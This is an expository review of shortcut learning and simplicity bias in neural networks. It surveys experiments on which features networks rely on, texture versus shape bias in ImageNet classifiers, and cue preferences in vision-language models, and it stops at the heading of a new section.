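# When neural networks take shortcuts that simplicity did not predict

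## Simplicity as a predictor of shortcuts

Shortcut learning is the tendency of neural networks to solve a task with a cue that works on the training data but fails elsewhere. A neural network computes its answers using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels on a set of examples. The network can learn to use any property of the examples that produces matching answers. For example, cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so a network trained to recognise cows can label nearly all its training pictures correctly by detecting grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes how such networks fail when the cow stands on a beach.

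In this field, a feature is any property of the input that a network can use to predict the label. Its predictivity is the share of training examples in which it gives the right label on its own. The shape of the cow is the core feature, which the designer wants the network to use and which stays valid wherever the cow stands. Grass is a shortcut, also called a spurious feature or cue. If every cow in the training set stands on grass and no other animal does, both features have a predictivity of 100 per cent, so the training data don't favour either.

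Ordinary testing does not expose shortcuts, because the test images are usually a random part of the same data. If the cows in that data stand on grass, a network can pass the test by recognizing grass. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy set of stars and moons. In the training images, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. A network could therefore classify these images by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. A small network classified new images of the same sort easily but dropped to random guessing when position no longer went with the class, which showed that it had learned position. Images with a star where the moons used to be provide a conflict test, in which two features that agreed in training point to different labels, so the network's answer shows which feature it uses.

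Conflict tests require a trained network, and somebody must already have thought of the suspect feature in order to build the test. A designer would rather know which unintended solutions to rule out before training, when photos of cows on beaches, for example, can still be added to the data. The most common theory for predicting these solutions relies on simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to fit their data with simple functions. Simplicity bias is one kind of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. If networks take the simplest feature that works, the designer can list the candidate features, rank them by simplicity, and deal with every one that is simpler than the core feature. This requires a measure of simplicity that can rank the features before training.

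### Measures of simplicity

Simplicity has many measures, and *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) finds no consensus among researchers on what "simple" means. Six definitions recur.

- Number of linear pieces. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, look at the decision boundary, the line or surface that separates inputs with different labels, and count the fewest straight pieces it needs to get the best possible accuracy from the feature.
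- Low frequency. A low-frequency function varies across the input space as a whole, without local fluctuations. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, found that networks learn such functions faster.
- Low sensitivity. For inputs made of bits, sensitivity is the number of single-bit changes that flip the output, usually averaged over all inputs. Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, treat it as the discrete counterpart of smoothness.
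- Small weights. Among networks that classify every training example with a given safety margin, the simplest is the one with the smallest weights. For a linear classifier, this picks the boundary that lies farthest from the nearest example.
- Linear decodability before training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, took untrained networks and checked how well a linear classifier could read each feature off their internal activity. Colour came out best, then shape, then texture.
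- Kolmogorov complexity. This is the length of the shortest program that computes the feature. No algorithm can calculate it in general, so researchers estimate it by other means.

Paren argues that all such measures track the information needed to describe a function, and should therefore mostly agree outside carefully constructed cases, but does not test this. A case where they disagree is easy to construct. For example, two features can be defined on 20-bit strings. Feature A is the string's parity, which is 1 when the number of ones is odd. Feature B depends only on the first ten bits and looks up its value in a randomly filled table of 1,024 binary entries. Changing any single bit flips A, so A has a sensitivity of 20, the maximum. B ignores the last ten bits and flips about half the time when one of the first ten changes, so its average sensitivity is about 5, which makes it much simpler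 than A by this measure. But A is simpler by Kolmogorov complexity, because a one-line program computes it, while any program for B has to contain the whole table, about 1,024 bits with no pattern to compress.

At least for parity, real networks' behaviour fits the sensitivity measure better. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, struggled to learn parity. Paren uses parity over a hidden subset of bits as a standard hard case, and avoids the dispute over definitions by referring to a feature's availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it.

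### Where the prediction held

The best-known early evidence for the theory came from Shah and colleagues in 2020. They built data sets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly and differed only in simplicity. In one, each input was a list of fifty numbers. A single threshold on the first number separated the two classes. Along each of the other forty-nine, the classes alternated in five slabs, so separating them took four thresholds. To see which features a trained network relied on, they randomised one set of features at a time, so that its values no longer carried any information about the label. They then scored the network on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. The score fell to 0.50 when they randomised the first number, but stayed at 1.00 when they randomised all of the other forty-nine.

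Shah and colleagues then repeated the test with pictures. Each image was a collage of a handwritten digit from MNIST above a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. One class always paired a zero with a car and the other a one with a truck, so either the digit or the photograph was enough to identify the label. Four standard convolutional networks, trained on 50,000 such images, relied on the digit alone. Across three different choices of digits and vehicles, randomising the digits reduced their scores to between 0.50 and 0.54, while randomising the photographs did not change them. One of the four networks reached 95.4 per cent on the photographs when no digit was present, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

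In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, networks relied on a simple feature even though more complex features predicted the label better. The researchers added noise to the linear feature until it gave the right label only 95 per cent of the time, and combined it with forty-nine features of seven slabs each, every one of which predicted the label perfectly. Networks trained on the slab features alone reached 100 per cent accuracy. When the noisy linear feature was present, they settled at about 95 per cent and ignored the slabs, even after a search over 180 combinations of training settings.

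Shah and colleagues' work also shows that the choice of simplicity measure matters. For a network with one hidden layer, they proved that training puts more weight on a linear feature than on a three-slab feature, by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. The slab weights barely move from their random starting values. A classifier with the widest margin, which the small-weights measure favours, would have used both features equally. Counting linear pieces therefore predicted the network's preference correctly on these data, while the margin did not.

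The collage is a weaker test than the synthetic data, where the number of pieces follows from the construction. For digits and photographs, the experimenters relied on an analogy in which the digit corresponds to the linear feature and the photograph to the slabs. Few people would dispute that the digit is simpler, but the experimenters did not measure this. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) makes the related criticism that this whole line of work stayed with half-artificial data because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature.

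Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, estimated the complexity of the competing features. Their images showed simple drawn shapes that varied in colour, shape, scale and orientation. In the training set, the four features varied together across three classes, so any one of them was enough to predict the class perfectly. A test with all combinations of the features then showed which one each network had learned to use. Three different architectures (a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer) all relied mainly on colour, with an accuracy near 100 per cent when colour defined the right answer. For the fully connected network and the transformer, accuracy on the other features was at the chance level of 33.3 per cent. The convolutional network also used scale a little, then shape, then orientation. The order held over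 ten runs with different random starting weights.

Scimeca and colleagues measured each feature's complexity by the number of parameters in the smallest convolutional network that could fit its labels with under 1 per cent error. Colour needed 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The convolutional network preferred the features in the same order, from simplest to most complex. Four features would match that order by chance one time in 24.

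Their explanation is based on how many settings of a network's weights produce each function. If one picks the weights at random, the probability of getting a function f is at most about 2^(−aK(f)+b), where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f and a and b are constants. Complex functions therefore occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible weights, and training is more likely to find a simple one. Because the inequality is only an upper bound, it does not guarantee that any particular simple function is common.

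This study still gives designers several reasons for caution. The complexity estimate came from the same family of networks whose behaviour it was meant to explain, so it may reflect what such networks learn easily more than the length of any program. Scimeca and colleagues also measured how far they could push a network's weights away from a solution before retraining led to another feature, and this gave a different order, with shape ahead of scale. In photographs of faces, where ethnicity won over gender and gender over age, none of the three explained the network's perfect score on data where all the features agreed. The network was also using a cue that nobody had labelled, and a ranking can only cover the features a designer has listed.

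Both studies left open what a network does when the simplest feature narrows down the answer without settling it. To test this, Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, rebuilt the digit-photograph collage with four labels (car, truck, cat and dog). The photograph determined the label, but the digit 1 appeared only with cars and cats, so it cut the options to two. In testing, Du combined digits and photographs freely. The network labelled 99.73 per cent of the images with a 1 as car or cat. When the photograph under the 1 showed a dog, the network called it a cat 99.00 per cent of the time. It followed the digit first, then used the photograph to choose between the two remaining labels. When the digit did determine the label, the network followed it and was right 99.24 per cent of the time, whatever the photograph showed.

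This suggests that networks use complex features rather than ignoring them altogether, but only after the simpler ones and only as far as the training labels require. Du warns that such clean hierarchies of features may be hard to find outside synthetic data. A popular remedy for shortcuts keeps the trained network and retrains only its last layer, on data without the shortcut. This raised accuracy on the freely combined images from 49 to 68 per cent, while a network trained on photographs alone reached 88 per cent. The first network had apparently never learned some of the information needed to classify the photographs, or had lost it before the last layer.

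These results came from experiments, but in June 2026 *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gave a proof for a nonlinear network trained in the ordinary way, from random weights to final test accuracy. It analysed a case small enough to follow by hand. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the field's basic optimizer, uses the errors on a small batch of examples to update the weights. Each input in the model is a list of d entries, all +1 or −1. The label, −x₁x₂, is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they match, a function called exclusive or (XOR). Neither entry alone helps predict the label. The third entry, x₃, is the shortcut, and it equals the label in all but a share λ of the examples. The remaining entries are noise.

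The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer, trained for about as long as it would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. As d grows, the network's accuracy tends to 1 on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and to 0 on examples where they conflict.

The mechanism has two stages. In the first, the weights for both features grow exponentially, but x₃ comes to dominate because it correlates with the label by itself, which makes its initial push larger by a factor of about √d. In the second, the shortcut already produces confident correct answers for nearly all the data. An example's effect on the weights shrinks exponentially as the network becomes more confident in the correct answer, so little gradient remains to build up the XOR feature.

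The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as d grows, so that conflicting examples all but vanish from the training data. In simulations with a fixed λ, a hundred entries and enough conflicting examples, the weights for the shortcut first grew and then shrank, and XOR emerged after about 500 steps. The network ended up with some neurons for XOR and others that still carried the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyze a simplified version with a single neuron, in which the core feature grows at the rate 2λ(1−λ)·ln((1−λ)/λ). This rate is about 0.40 when a tenth of the examples conflict and about 0.09 when a hundredth do, so the core feature emerges more than four times as slowly in the second case. Simplicity predicts the order of learning here, but whether the network still relies on the shortcut at the end depends on λ and the length of training, which no measure of simplicity includes.

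Predicting only the order in which a network learns features is still useful. Just Train Twice, a popular correction method, stops a first training run early and treats the examples the network gets wrong as those where the shortcut fails. This makes sense only if the network learns the shortcut first. LaBonte and Muthukumar justify that assumption in their setting and give a minimum length for the first run.

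### Three ways the prediction can fail

In all of these successes, one feature was much simpler than the other. Almost any measure on the list would rank a digit as simpler than a photograph, colour as simpler than orientation, and one entry as simpler than a product of two. The results therefore provide little evidence about features that are closer in simplicity, or about which measure a designer should trust when the measures disagree. The prediction can go wrong in three ways.

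Simplicity fails most plainly as a predictor when the network learns the more complex feature, and the designer then guards against the wrong shortcut. Low sensitivity is a measure with a good record on transformers, but even well-founded predictions from it can be wrong. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) used it to explain why transformers generally fail to recover a target function from noisy inputs. The best rule for noisy data often has lower sensitivity than the target, and the transformer learns a rule of that kind. But *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) reports a failed prediction. Its theorems, which concern randomly initialised transformers and long inputs, imply that FIRST, a function whose output depends only on the first bit, should be effectively unlearnable, yet transformers learned it at practical input lengths. Most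 other measures would have ranked FIRST among the simplest functions.

The candidate features can also be equally simple, and simplicity then does not predict which one a network will use. Shah and colleagues trained networks on a data set in which every feature had five slabs. Networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, came to rely on different features. Averaging the answers of ten such networks improved accuracy by about 20 per cent, since each had learned something the others had not. Averaging did not help on the data with the noisy linear feature, where every network relied on that one feature and made the same mistakes. When features are equally simple, one clean conflict test tells a designer little, because a network trained with another seed may rely on a different feature.

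Finally, the feature a network relies on can depend on a training choice that the simplicity measure ignores. In the stars and moons example, Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken the position shortcut, because it applies the same weights at every position in the image. Yet position is an equally simple property of the image whichever network is used. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) reports another case, using coloured digits, where colour was the shortcut and the digit the core feature. Adding random noise to the images made the networks rely more on colour, which simplicity might still explain, since noise arguably makes a digit harder to read. But smaller training batches reduced the reliance on colour, and batch size doesn't change either feature. In the paper's mathematical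 model, which assumes separate parts of the network for the two features, training on the full data set at every step favours the shortcut, while training on small batches favours the core feature. A ranking computed from the features alone is the same at every batch size, so it is wrong for some of the runs wherever batch size determines which feature the network relies on.

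## Texture and shape in ImageNet classifiers

The preference for texture over shape in photographs is one of the best-studied preferences that depend on training choices. Many researchers once assumed that convolutional networks recognise objects much as people do, by assembling edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this assumption with images in which texture and shape conflict. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

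The images came from style transfer, which repaints one picture in the colours and surface patterns of another. Combining 160 photographs of objects with 48 of textures, such as elephant skin or many bottles side by side, gave 1,280 images, including a cat with the skin of an elephant. All four networks had classified every source photograph correctly, so each shape and texture was recognisable before the mixing. Ten people and the four networks then assigned each image to one of 16 everyday categories. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. The figure was 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16, all of them standard convolutional networks.

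These percentages are the networks' shape bias, which is the number of shape matches divided by the total number of shape and texture matches. For example, a ResNet-50 used as the baseline in later work gave the shape's label on 11.7 per cent of the images and the texture's label on 48.4 per cent, so its shape bias is 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4) = 19.5 per cent. A network with a score below 50 per cent is texture-biased.

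The other 39.9 per cent of this network's answers matched neither cue, and the measure excludes them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network with 8 per cent shape matches and 2 per cent texture matches gets the same score as one with 80 and 20. The score can also rise when a network gets worse at texture without getting better at shape. Papers also differ in how they average the score. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for instance, reports the median of the per-category scores, so small differences between papers mean little.

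### Why texture looked like the easier cue

Geirhos and colleagues suggested that texture was a shortcut and compared the networks' behaviour to Occam's razor: "If textures are sufficient, why should a CNN [convolutional neural network] learn much else?" A texture detector can work on any small patch of an image, while a shape detector has to combine distant parts.

Evidence that textures are nearly sufficient for classifying ImageNet photographs came from BagNets, networks that classify an image from small patches and ignore how the patches are arranged. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet's top five predictions included the right label for 70.0 per cent of the photographs, compared with 92.9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50.

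Geirhos and colleagues then replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with that of a randomly chosen painting, which left the outlines mostly intact but made texture useless for predicting the label. The small-patch BagNet reached an accuracy of only 10.0 per cent on these images. A ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81 per cent, so the architecture could learn to rely on shape. They concluded that the texture bias came from the ImageNet data. They wrote that texture "may be easier", but didn't measure which cue a network learns more easily.

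Whether texture counts as simpler than shape depends on the measure of simplicity. Shape is easier than texture to decode linearly from an untrained network, so a designer who measured simplicity this way would have expected ImageNet networks to rely on shape.

### Learning shape from letters

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, directly tested whether networks learn shape or texture more easily. Their cleanest test used figures that the psychologist David Navon introduced in the 1970s, in which many copies of a small letter form one large letter. The large letter stands for shape and the small one for texture. One set of networks learned to name the large letter and another to name the small one. Both tasks have 26 possible answers and the same lowest possible error rate, so their accuracies can be compared.

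AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned it from fewer images and in less training time. A BagNet with patches of 17 by 17 pixels did better on the small letter than on the large one, which suggests that naming the large letter requires information from across the image. Shape is therefore not inherently hard for convolutional networks to learn, and ease of learning alone does not explain their behaviour on ImageNet.

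The experiment has two limits. First, the small letters are themselves shapes, so strictly it compares large-scale structure with small-scale structure, in images unlike photographs. Second, each network had to learn only one of the two letters, whereas in the experiments by Shah and colleagues both features predicted the label in the same training run and competed. A network might favor one of two competing cues even if they are equally easy to learn separately.

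Hermann and colleagues ran the same comparison on the style-transfer images and found that networks could learn shape from them too. They warn against reading much into the exact accuracies, because nobody knows how much of each cue survives the transfer. In an earlier test by Geirhos and colleagues, people asked to name the texture in these images were right only 14.2 per cent of the time, compared with 6.25 per cent for guessing.

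### Cropping and other augmentations

If shape is easy enough to learn, something in ImageNet training must favour texture. Hermann and colleagues suspected random cropping, a form of augmentation that nearly everyone used. Each time a photograph is used in training, the program cuts out a random rectangle covering 8 to 100 per cent of its area and resizes it to a fixed size. A small crop from a photograph of a dog usually contains fur, but often not the dog's outline.

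Suppose the outline is recognisable in six crops out of ten and the fur in nine out of ten. A network that relied only on shape would have to guess on four crops in ten, while a network that relied only on texture would have to guess on one. The two cues could differ this much in the crops the network receives even if they were equally predictive in the original photographs.

To test this, Hermann and colleagues trained four architectures with random crops and again with a fixed crop from the centre. Centre crops raised shape bias in all four:

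| Network | Random crops | Centre crops |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% |

Centre crops also reduced accuracy on ImageNet, from 76.6 to 70.7 per cent for ResNet-50. When the researchers kept random crops but raised their minimum area in steps from 8 to 64 per cent, shape bias increased and accuracy fell, as the explanation predicts.

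Other augmentations, namely colour distortion, blur and random noise, damage an object's texture more than its shape. Each raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 when applied alone to about half of the training images, and noise had the largest effect (30.7 per cent). Rotating the images by quarter turns made no difference. The effects added up when augmentations were combined. In the next table, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the last column gives accuracy on drawings of the ImageNet classes, which contain little texture.

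| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape matches | Texture matches | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the area | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
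| + augmentation of 75% of images, up from 50% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The final network prefers shape, although it has the same architecture as the baseline and was trained on the same photographs and labels. Shape matches more than tripled, so the higher score does not come only from fewer texture matches. ImageNet accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points, and most of the drop came after the change to larger crops. Colour distortion and blur did not reduce accuracy, and colour distortion alone brought most of the improvement on sketches.

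### Preference or predictivity

Whether these results count against simplicity bias depends on how augmentation changes the training data. If cropping makes shape less predictive than texture, a solution based on shape no longer fits that data as well as one based on texture. Because the two solutions don't fit equally well, the difference in fit would explain the network's reliance on texture without any appeal to inductive bias. The ImageNet result would then not be evidence for or against simplicity bias.

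The effect of larger crops supports this reading. ImageNet may also favour texture even before cropping. It contains many dog breeds with similar shapes, and Hermann and colleagues suggest that a network needs texture to tell them apart. That could explain why ResNet-50 had a shape bias of only 28.4 per cent even with centre crops.

But predictivity cannot be the whole explanation. In experiments by Hermann and colleagues, higher learning rates, which mean larger weight updates, and stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, also raised shape bias, though neither changes the images. They suggest that a high learning rate makes training noisier and so acts somewhat like noise in the images. If so, it changes which cue the network relies on without changing how predictive either cue is.

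Blur and noise are harder to interpret. They can remove a texture from some images, which lowers its predictivity, or make it harder to extract, which lowers its availability. Shape bias changes the same way in both cases. Separating them would require measuring how often each cue alone gives the right label in the augmented images, which Hermann and colleagues did not do. A designer can still learn from the crops to rank the cues in the images that reach the network rather than in the original photographs.

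### Smaller effects of objective and architecture

The training objective mattered less than augmentation. Hermann and colleagues compared ordinary training on labels with self-supervised training, in which a network first learns from unlabelled images and a classifier is then trained on top of it with labels. Learning to predict how far an image had been rotated raised shape bias from 29.8 to 47.0 per cent in AlexNet and from 21.9 to 32.3 per cent in ResNet-50, perhaps because a texture that looks the same at every angle does not help with the task. Another objective, which trains the network to represent altered copies of the same image similarly, reduced the shape bias of ResNet-50 to 14.4 per cent.

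The apparent preference for shape under a third objective, SimCLR, came from the augmentation rather than the objective. SimCLR, whose recipe includes colour distortion and blur, reached 37.0 per cent, while a ResNet-50 trained on labels with the same augmentations reached 40.4 per cent.

Architecture had small effects as well. AlexNet gave more shape answers than ResNet-50 under most objectives. Replacing convolution with attention, which combines nearby positions according to the image's content, left shape bias about the same (20.2 per cent, against 23.2 for the matching convolutional network). Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored 14.9, 20.3 and 36.7 per cent, so resembling the brain did not reliably produce a human-like shape bias.

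A texture-biased network may still represent shape. Hermann and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the internal activity of networks trained on ImageNet. At AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifiers recovered the shape of a conflict image 77.9 per cent of the time and its texture 65.6 per cent. Shape became harder to recover in later layers, so AlexNet had learned a good deal about shape but lost part of that information before the output.

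Changing one architectural setting can also alter which images a network classifies well. Max-pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of the network's internal image. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) spread the points of each neighbourhood further apart to cover a wider area, froze the convolution weights and retrained only the final layer. Accuracy rose from 92.9 to 93.4 per cent on silhouettes and from 84.7 to 86.4 per cent on traffic signs, but fell from 46.6 to 42.9 per cent on photographs of textures and from 71.5 to 58.7 per cent on dog breeds.

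Sawada and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards shape, but they did not run a conflict test. Accuracy on sketches, where a shift towards shape should have helped, fell slightly, from 54.5 to 53.6 per cent. The results are better evidence that the network lost texture than that it gained shape. They also support the suggestion about dogs, as does a second network in the study, trained on ImageNet with wider-spaced convolutions. It scored 57.6 per cent on sketches but only 45.0 per cent on dog breeds.

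In the same study, Sawada and colleagues propose a way to tell in advance whether a data set calls for a shape-biased network. A program smooths the fine detail out of each image and measures how similar the result is to the original. Sketches scored 0.999 and dogs 0.699, and they recommend the wider pooling for data sets above 0.8. Four of their six data sets scored above 0.8, and the wider pooling reduced accuracy on two of them.

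### Objections to the conflict images

All these shape-bias scores rely on the style-transfer images. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that these images skew the scores. The "texture" in them includes colour and pieces of outline, so an image with the texture of a chair, for example, contains recognisable parts of chairs. The texture fills the background as well as the object, and networks tend to favour features that cover more of an image. The people in the original study also answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the categories, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

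Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) found separate evidence for the objection about the background. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, they tested 86 networks on conflict images with the texture removed from the background. Shape-bias scores rose consistently, even though the object's shape was unchanged. The increase was about as large as the one from training on images with random painted textures.

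Burgert and colleagues also object to the forced choice between texture and shape. It leaves out colour, which can also compete with shape, as it does in maze-running agents. And a network may follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues without depending on it in ordinary images. They therefore removed one cue at a time from normal photographs and measured how much accuracy remained.

Cutting each image into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the patches disrupted global shape. A six-by-six grid disrupted local shape, the form of an object's parts. A filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from 16 categories, and the people chose from written names instead of icons. The table shows accuracy after each change as a share of accuracy on the original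 photographs.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, old recipe | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

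The old training recipe for ResNet-50 used only basic augmentation. The modern recipe, with longer training and stronger augmentation and regularisation, more than doubled the accuracy that the network kept without local shape. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept slightly more. CLIP, which is trained to match images with their captions, came closest to people. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no built-in texture bias, and that the older ones depend mainly on local shape.

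The comparison between cues is weaker than the comparison between networks, because the changes to the images differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter leaves about 52 per cent of the texture signal in an image, while the fine shuffle leaves only about 18 per cent of the shape signal. Some of the larger drop for shape may therefore come from the stronger change. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between patches. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some modern augmentations resemble patch shuffling, so networks trained with them may have an advantage on that test.

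The dispute is partly about which structures count as textures. Geirhos and colleagues count many bottles side by side as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would call the form of a bottle's neck local shape. Both groups found that the older ResNet-50 depends heavily on small structures and that training can change this. Whether those structures count as textures affects any attempt to rank texture and shape by simplicity.

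### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues then used the same method on other kinds of image. They trained ResNet-50 with basic augmentation on five medical data sets and five sets of satellite or aerial photographs, and compared the results with those from five sets of everyday photographs. On everyday photographs, disrupting local shape reduced accuracy most, while changing texture or colour had little effect.

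The network depended strongly on colour on every medical data set except the chest X-rays, which have no colour. This fits the role of colour in diagnosing skin lesions or stained tissue. Reducing texture had a moderate effect on images of tissue and blood cells, but hardly any on images of skin and retinas. On satellite images, the network depended much more on texture, and somewhat on colour. Many of these classes, such as fields or residential areas, have a typical surface pattern but no typical outline.

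The architecture was the same in all three domains, so no fixed order of shape, texture and colour describes which cues a ResNet-50 will use. A simplicity ranking could still be right if it accounted for how predictive each cue is in each data set. A designer would have to measure that predictivity first, and it may explain most of the difference between the domains.

### Replies and newer tests

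Kim and colleagues agree that the conflict images are unreliable. Across many convolutional networks, the top answer among all 1,000 ImageNet classes matched the shape in an average of only 4 per cent of the images and the texture in 21 per cent. The usual scoring restricts the answers to a few categories, which hides how often networks recognise neither cue. People also disagreed with one another about the textures. But Kim and colleagues think that Burgert and colleagues' method overlooks some low-level texture cues and still relies on ratios.

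Their alternative tests shape and texture separately. It uses cleaned-up shapes from ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and textures from ten that people recognise by texture, such as strawberries. Each image's score is one divided by the rank of the right label in the network's full list of answers, so a right label ranked second scores a half. On this test, the strong texture bias nearly disappeared. Texture made up 49 per cent of a standard ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 77 per cent on the conflict images.

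Kim and colleagues also compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 and found that the more accurate ones tended to be better at recognising both texture and shape. This fits poorly with the idea that a network has to give up texture to gain shape. However, they judged their test partly by whether it confirmed the effects they expected from each training method, so its agreement with those expectations is less informative. The two cues also never appear in the same image, so the test measures how well a network recognises each one but not which one it follows when they conflict.

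Doshi and colleagues measured the use of whole shapes in another way. They generated pairs of images in which the same 16 patches are arranged to show different animals, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network scores on a pair only if it classifies both images correctly, which it cannot do from the patches alone. BagNets scored between 1 and 6 per cent. Training on painted textures raised shape bias substantially but barely improved this score, so a network with a higher shape bias does not necessarily make better use of the whole shape.

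Transformers trained with different objectives and data got very different scores on this test. An ordinary vision transformer trained on labels named both animals in 23.6 per cent of the pairs. SigLIP, a vision transformer of the same size trained to match images with text, named both in 77.8 per cent, although the two had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet's ordinary photographs, which is the measure most designers look at. DINOv2, a transformer of similar size trained without labels or text, named both in 61.1 per cent.

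### Vision-language models

Language may also change the preference. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that networks trained with guidance from language rely markedly more on shape than standard ones when the two cues conflict. Vision-language models connect an image network to a language model so that a user can ask questions about a picture. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues gave such models the original conflict images and asked which of 16 options best described each one (*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, 2024). Shape bias ranged from 52.9 to 73.8 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for ResNet-50 and 96 per cent for humans.

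Much of this comes from the image network. CLIP, the image network in many of the models, has a shape bias of about 60 per cent by itself. The complete models' shape bias ranged from 9.5 points below to 7.4 points above that of their own image networks. The models whose confidence the researchers could examine placed almost all of it on a single answer, even though the image network had passed on information about both shape and texture.

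Prompts could shift the models' preference between shape and texture, but only within limits. Gavrikov and colleagues tried instructions that mentioned shape or texture, and also used a language model to search for more effective wording. For one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, shape bias ranged from 49 to 72 per cent depending on the prompt, with little effect on accuracy. Prompts for texture usually had more effect than prompts for shape, perhaps because the models already favoured shape. People showed a similar limit in the original study, where their shape bias fell only to about 70 per cent when the experimenters told them to ignore shape.

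*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma-4, on seven pairs or triples of conflicting cues, none of which was shape against texture. The most similar test combined the coarse structure of one image (its low spatial frequencies) with the fine detail of another. People followed the coarse structure 79.5 per cent of the time, and no model did so more than 61.0 per cent of the time. Gemma-4 models more often followed the fine detail, while InternVL3.5 and most Qwen3.5 models more often followed the coarse structure. A ranking of the two cues computed from the images alone would therefore be wrong for one group or the other.

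Prompts worked almost perfectly for some cues. Given two pictures side by side, models named the left or the right one on request nearly 100 per cent of the time. Given an object and a conflicting written word, they named whichever the prompt specified at least 96 per cent of the time. But the best prompts for coarse structure reached only 57 to 68 per cent, and those for fine detail 48 to 67 per cent. Giving the models five worked examples hardly helped with either.

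Gavrikov and colleagues traced the difference to the information that reaches the language model. A prompt cannot select information that the language model has trouble extracting. Linear classifiers could decode left and right, or object and word, from the models' internal activity with 96 to 99 per cent accuracy, but coarse and fine content with at most 72 per cent accuracy.

The researchers then kept all the weights of two models fixed and trained 32 additional input vectors for the image network. With one set of vectors, InternVL3.5 followed coarse structure 98.8 per cent of the time, and with another it followed fine detail 98.7 per cent of the time. The corresponding figures for Qwen3.5 were 99.3 and 87.4 per cent. Under a neutral prompt, Qwen3.5 had shown only a moderate preference for coarse structure, at 55.8 per cent, which gave little indication of how much its preference could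 change in either direction with the same weights.

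## Large features preferred over small ones

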